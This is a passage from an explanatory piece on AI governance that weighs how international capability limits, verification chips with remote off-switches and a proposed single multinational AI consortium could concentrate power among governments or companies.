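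Some critics worry more about who would control the limits. A government could set a threshold just above the capabilities of a favoured company's systems, or exempt that company's work as a military project. This would be harder if thresholds were published and applied to everyone, and if courts could review exemptions. An international agreement might also help, because foreign governments would have a strong reason to object if an American or Chinese company could ignore it.

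Chinese leaders would have less reason to trust an agreement that seemed designed to hold China back. Exame reports that Chinese state media described Amodei's call in September for a slower pace as a disguised attempt to contain China. Unlike a freeze, a cap at a fixed level would let China catch up, which makes it easier for China to accept but harder for the United States.

Verification systems could themselves concentrate power. If chips contained a device that let an international body switch them off, whoever controlled the device could shut down a country's hospitals and banks along with its AI research. Baker and colleagues say that their methods need safeguards against such abuse. Devices could be designed to record what chips do without being able to stop them, or an off switch could require keys from several countries.

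Under a 2023 proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, a single multinational consortium would develop the most advanced AI, and its members would forbid everyone else to do so. This would end the race between members, but people outside the consortium would depend on the judgement of one organization.

Power could also become concentrated without limits. In six of Field and colleagues' interviews, participants worried that whoever first automated AI research could get far ahead of everyone else. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most advanced systems for themselves. Shared limits would let competitors catch up, and inspections would give other countries some warning of who was ahead.
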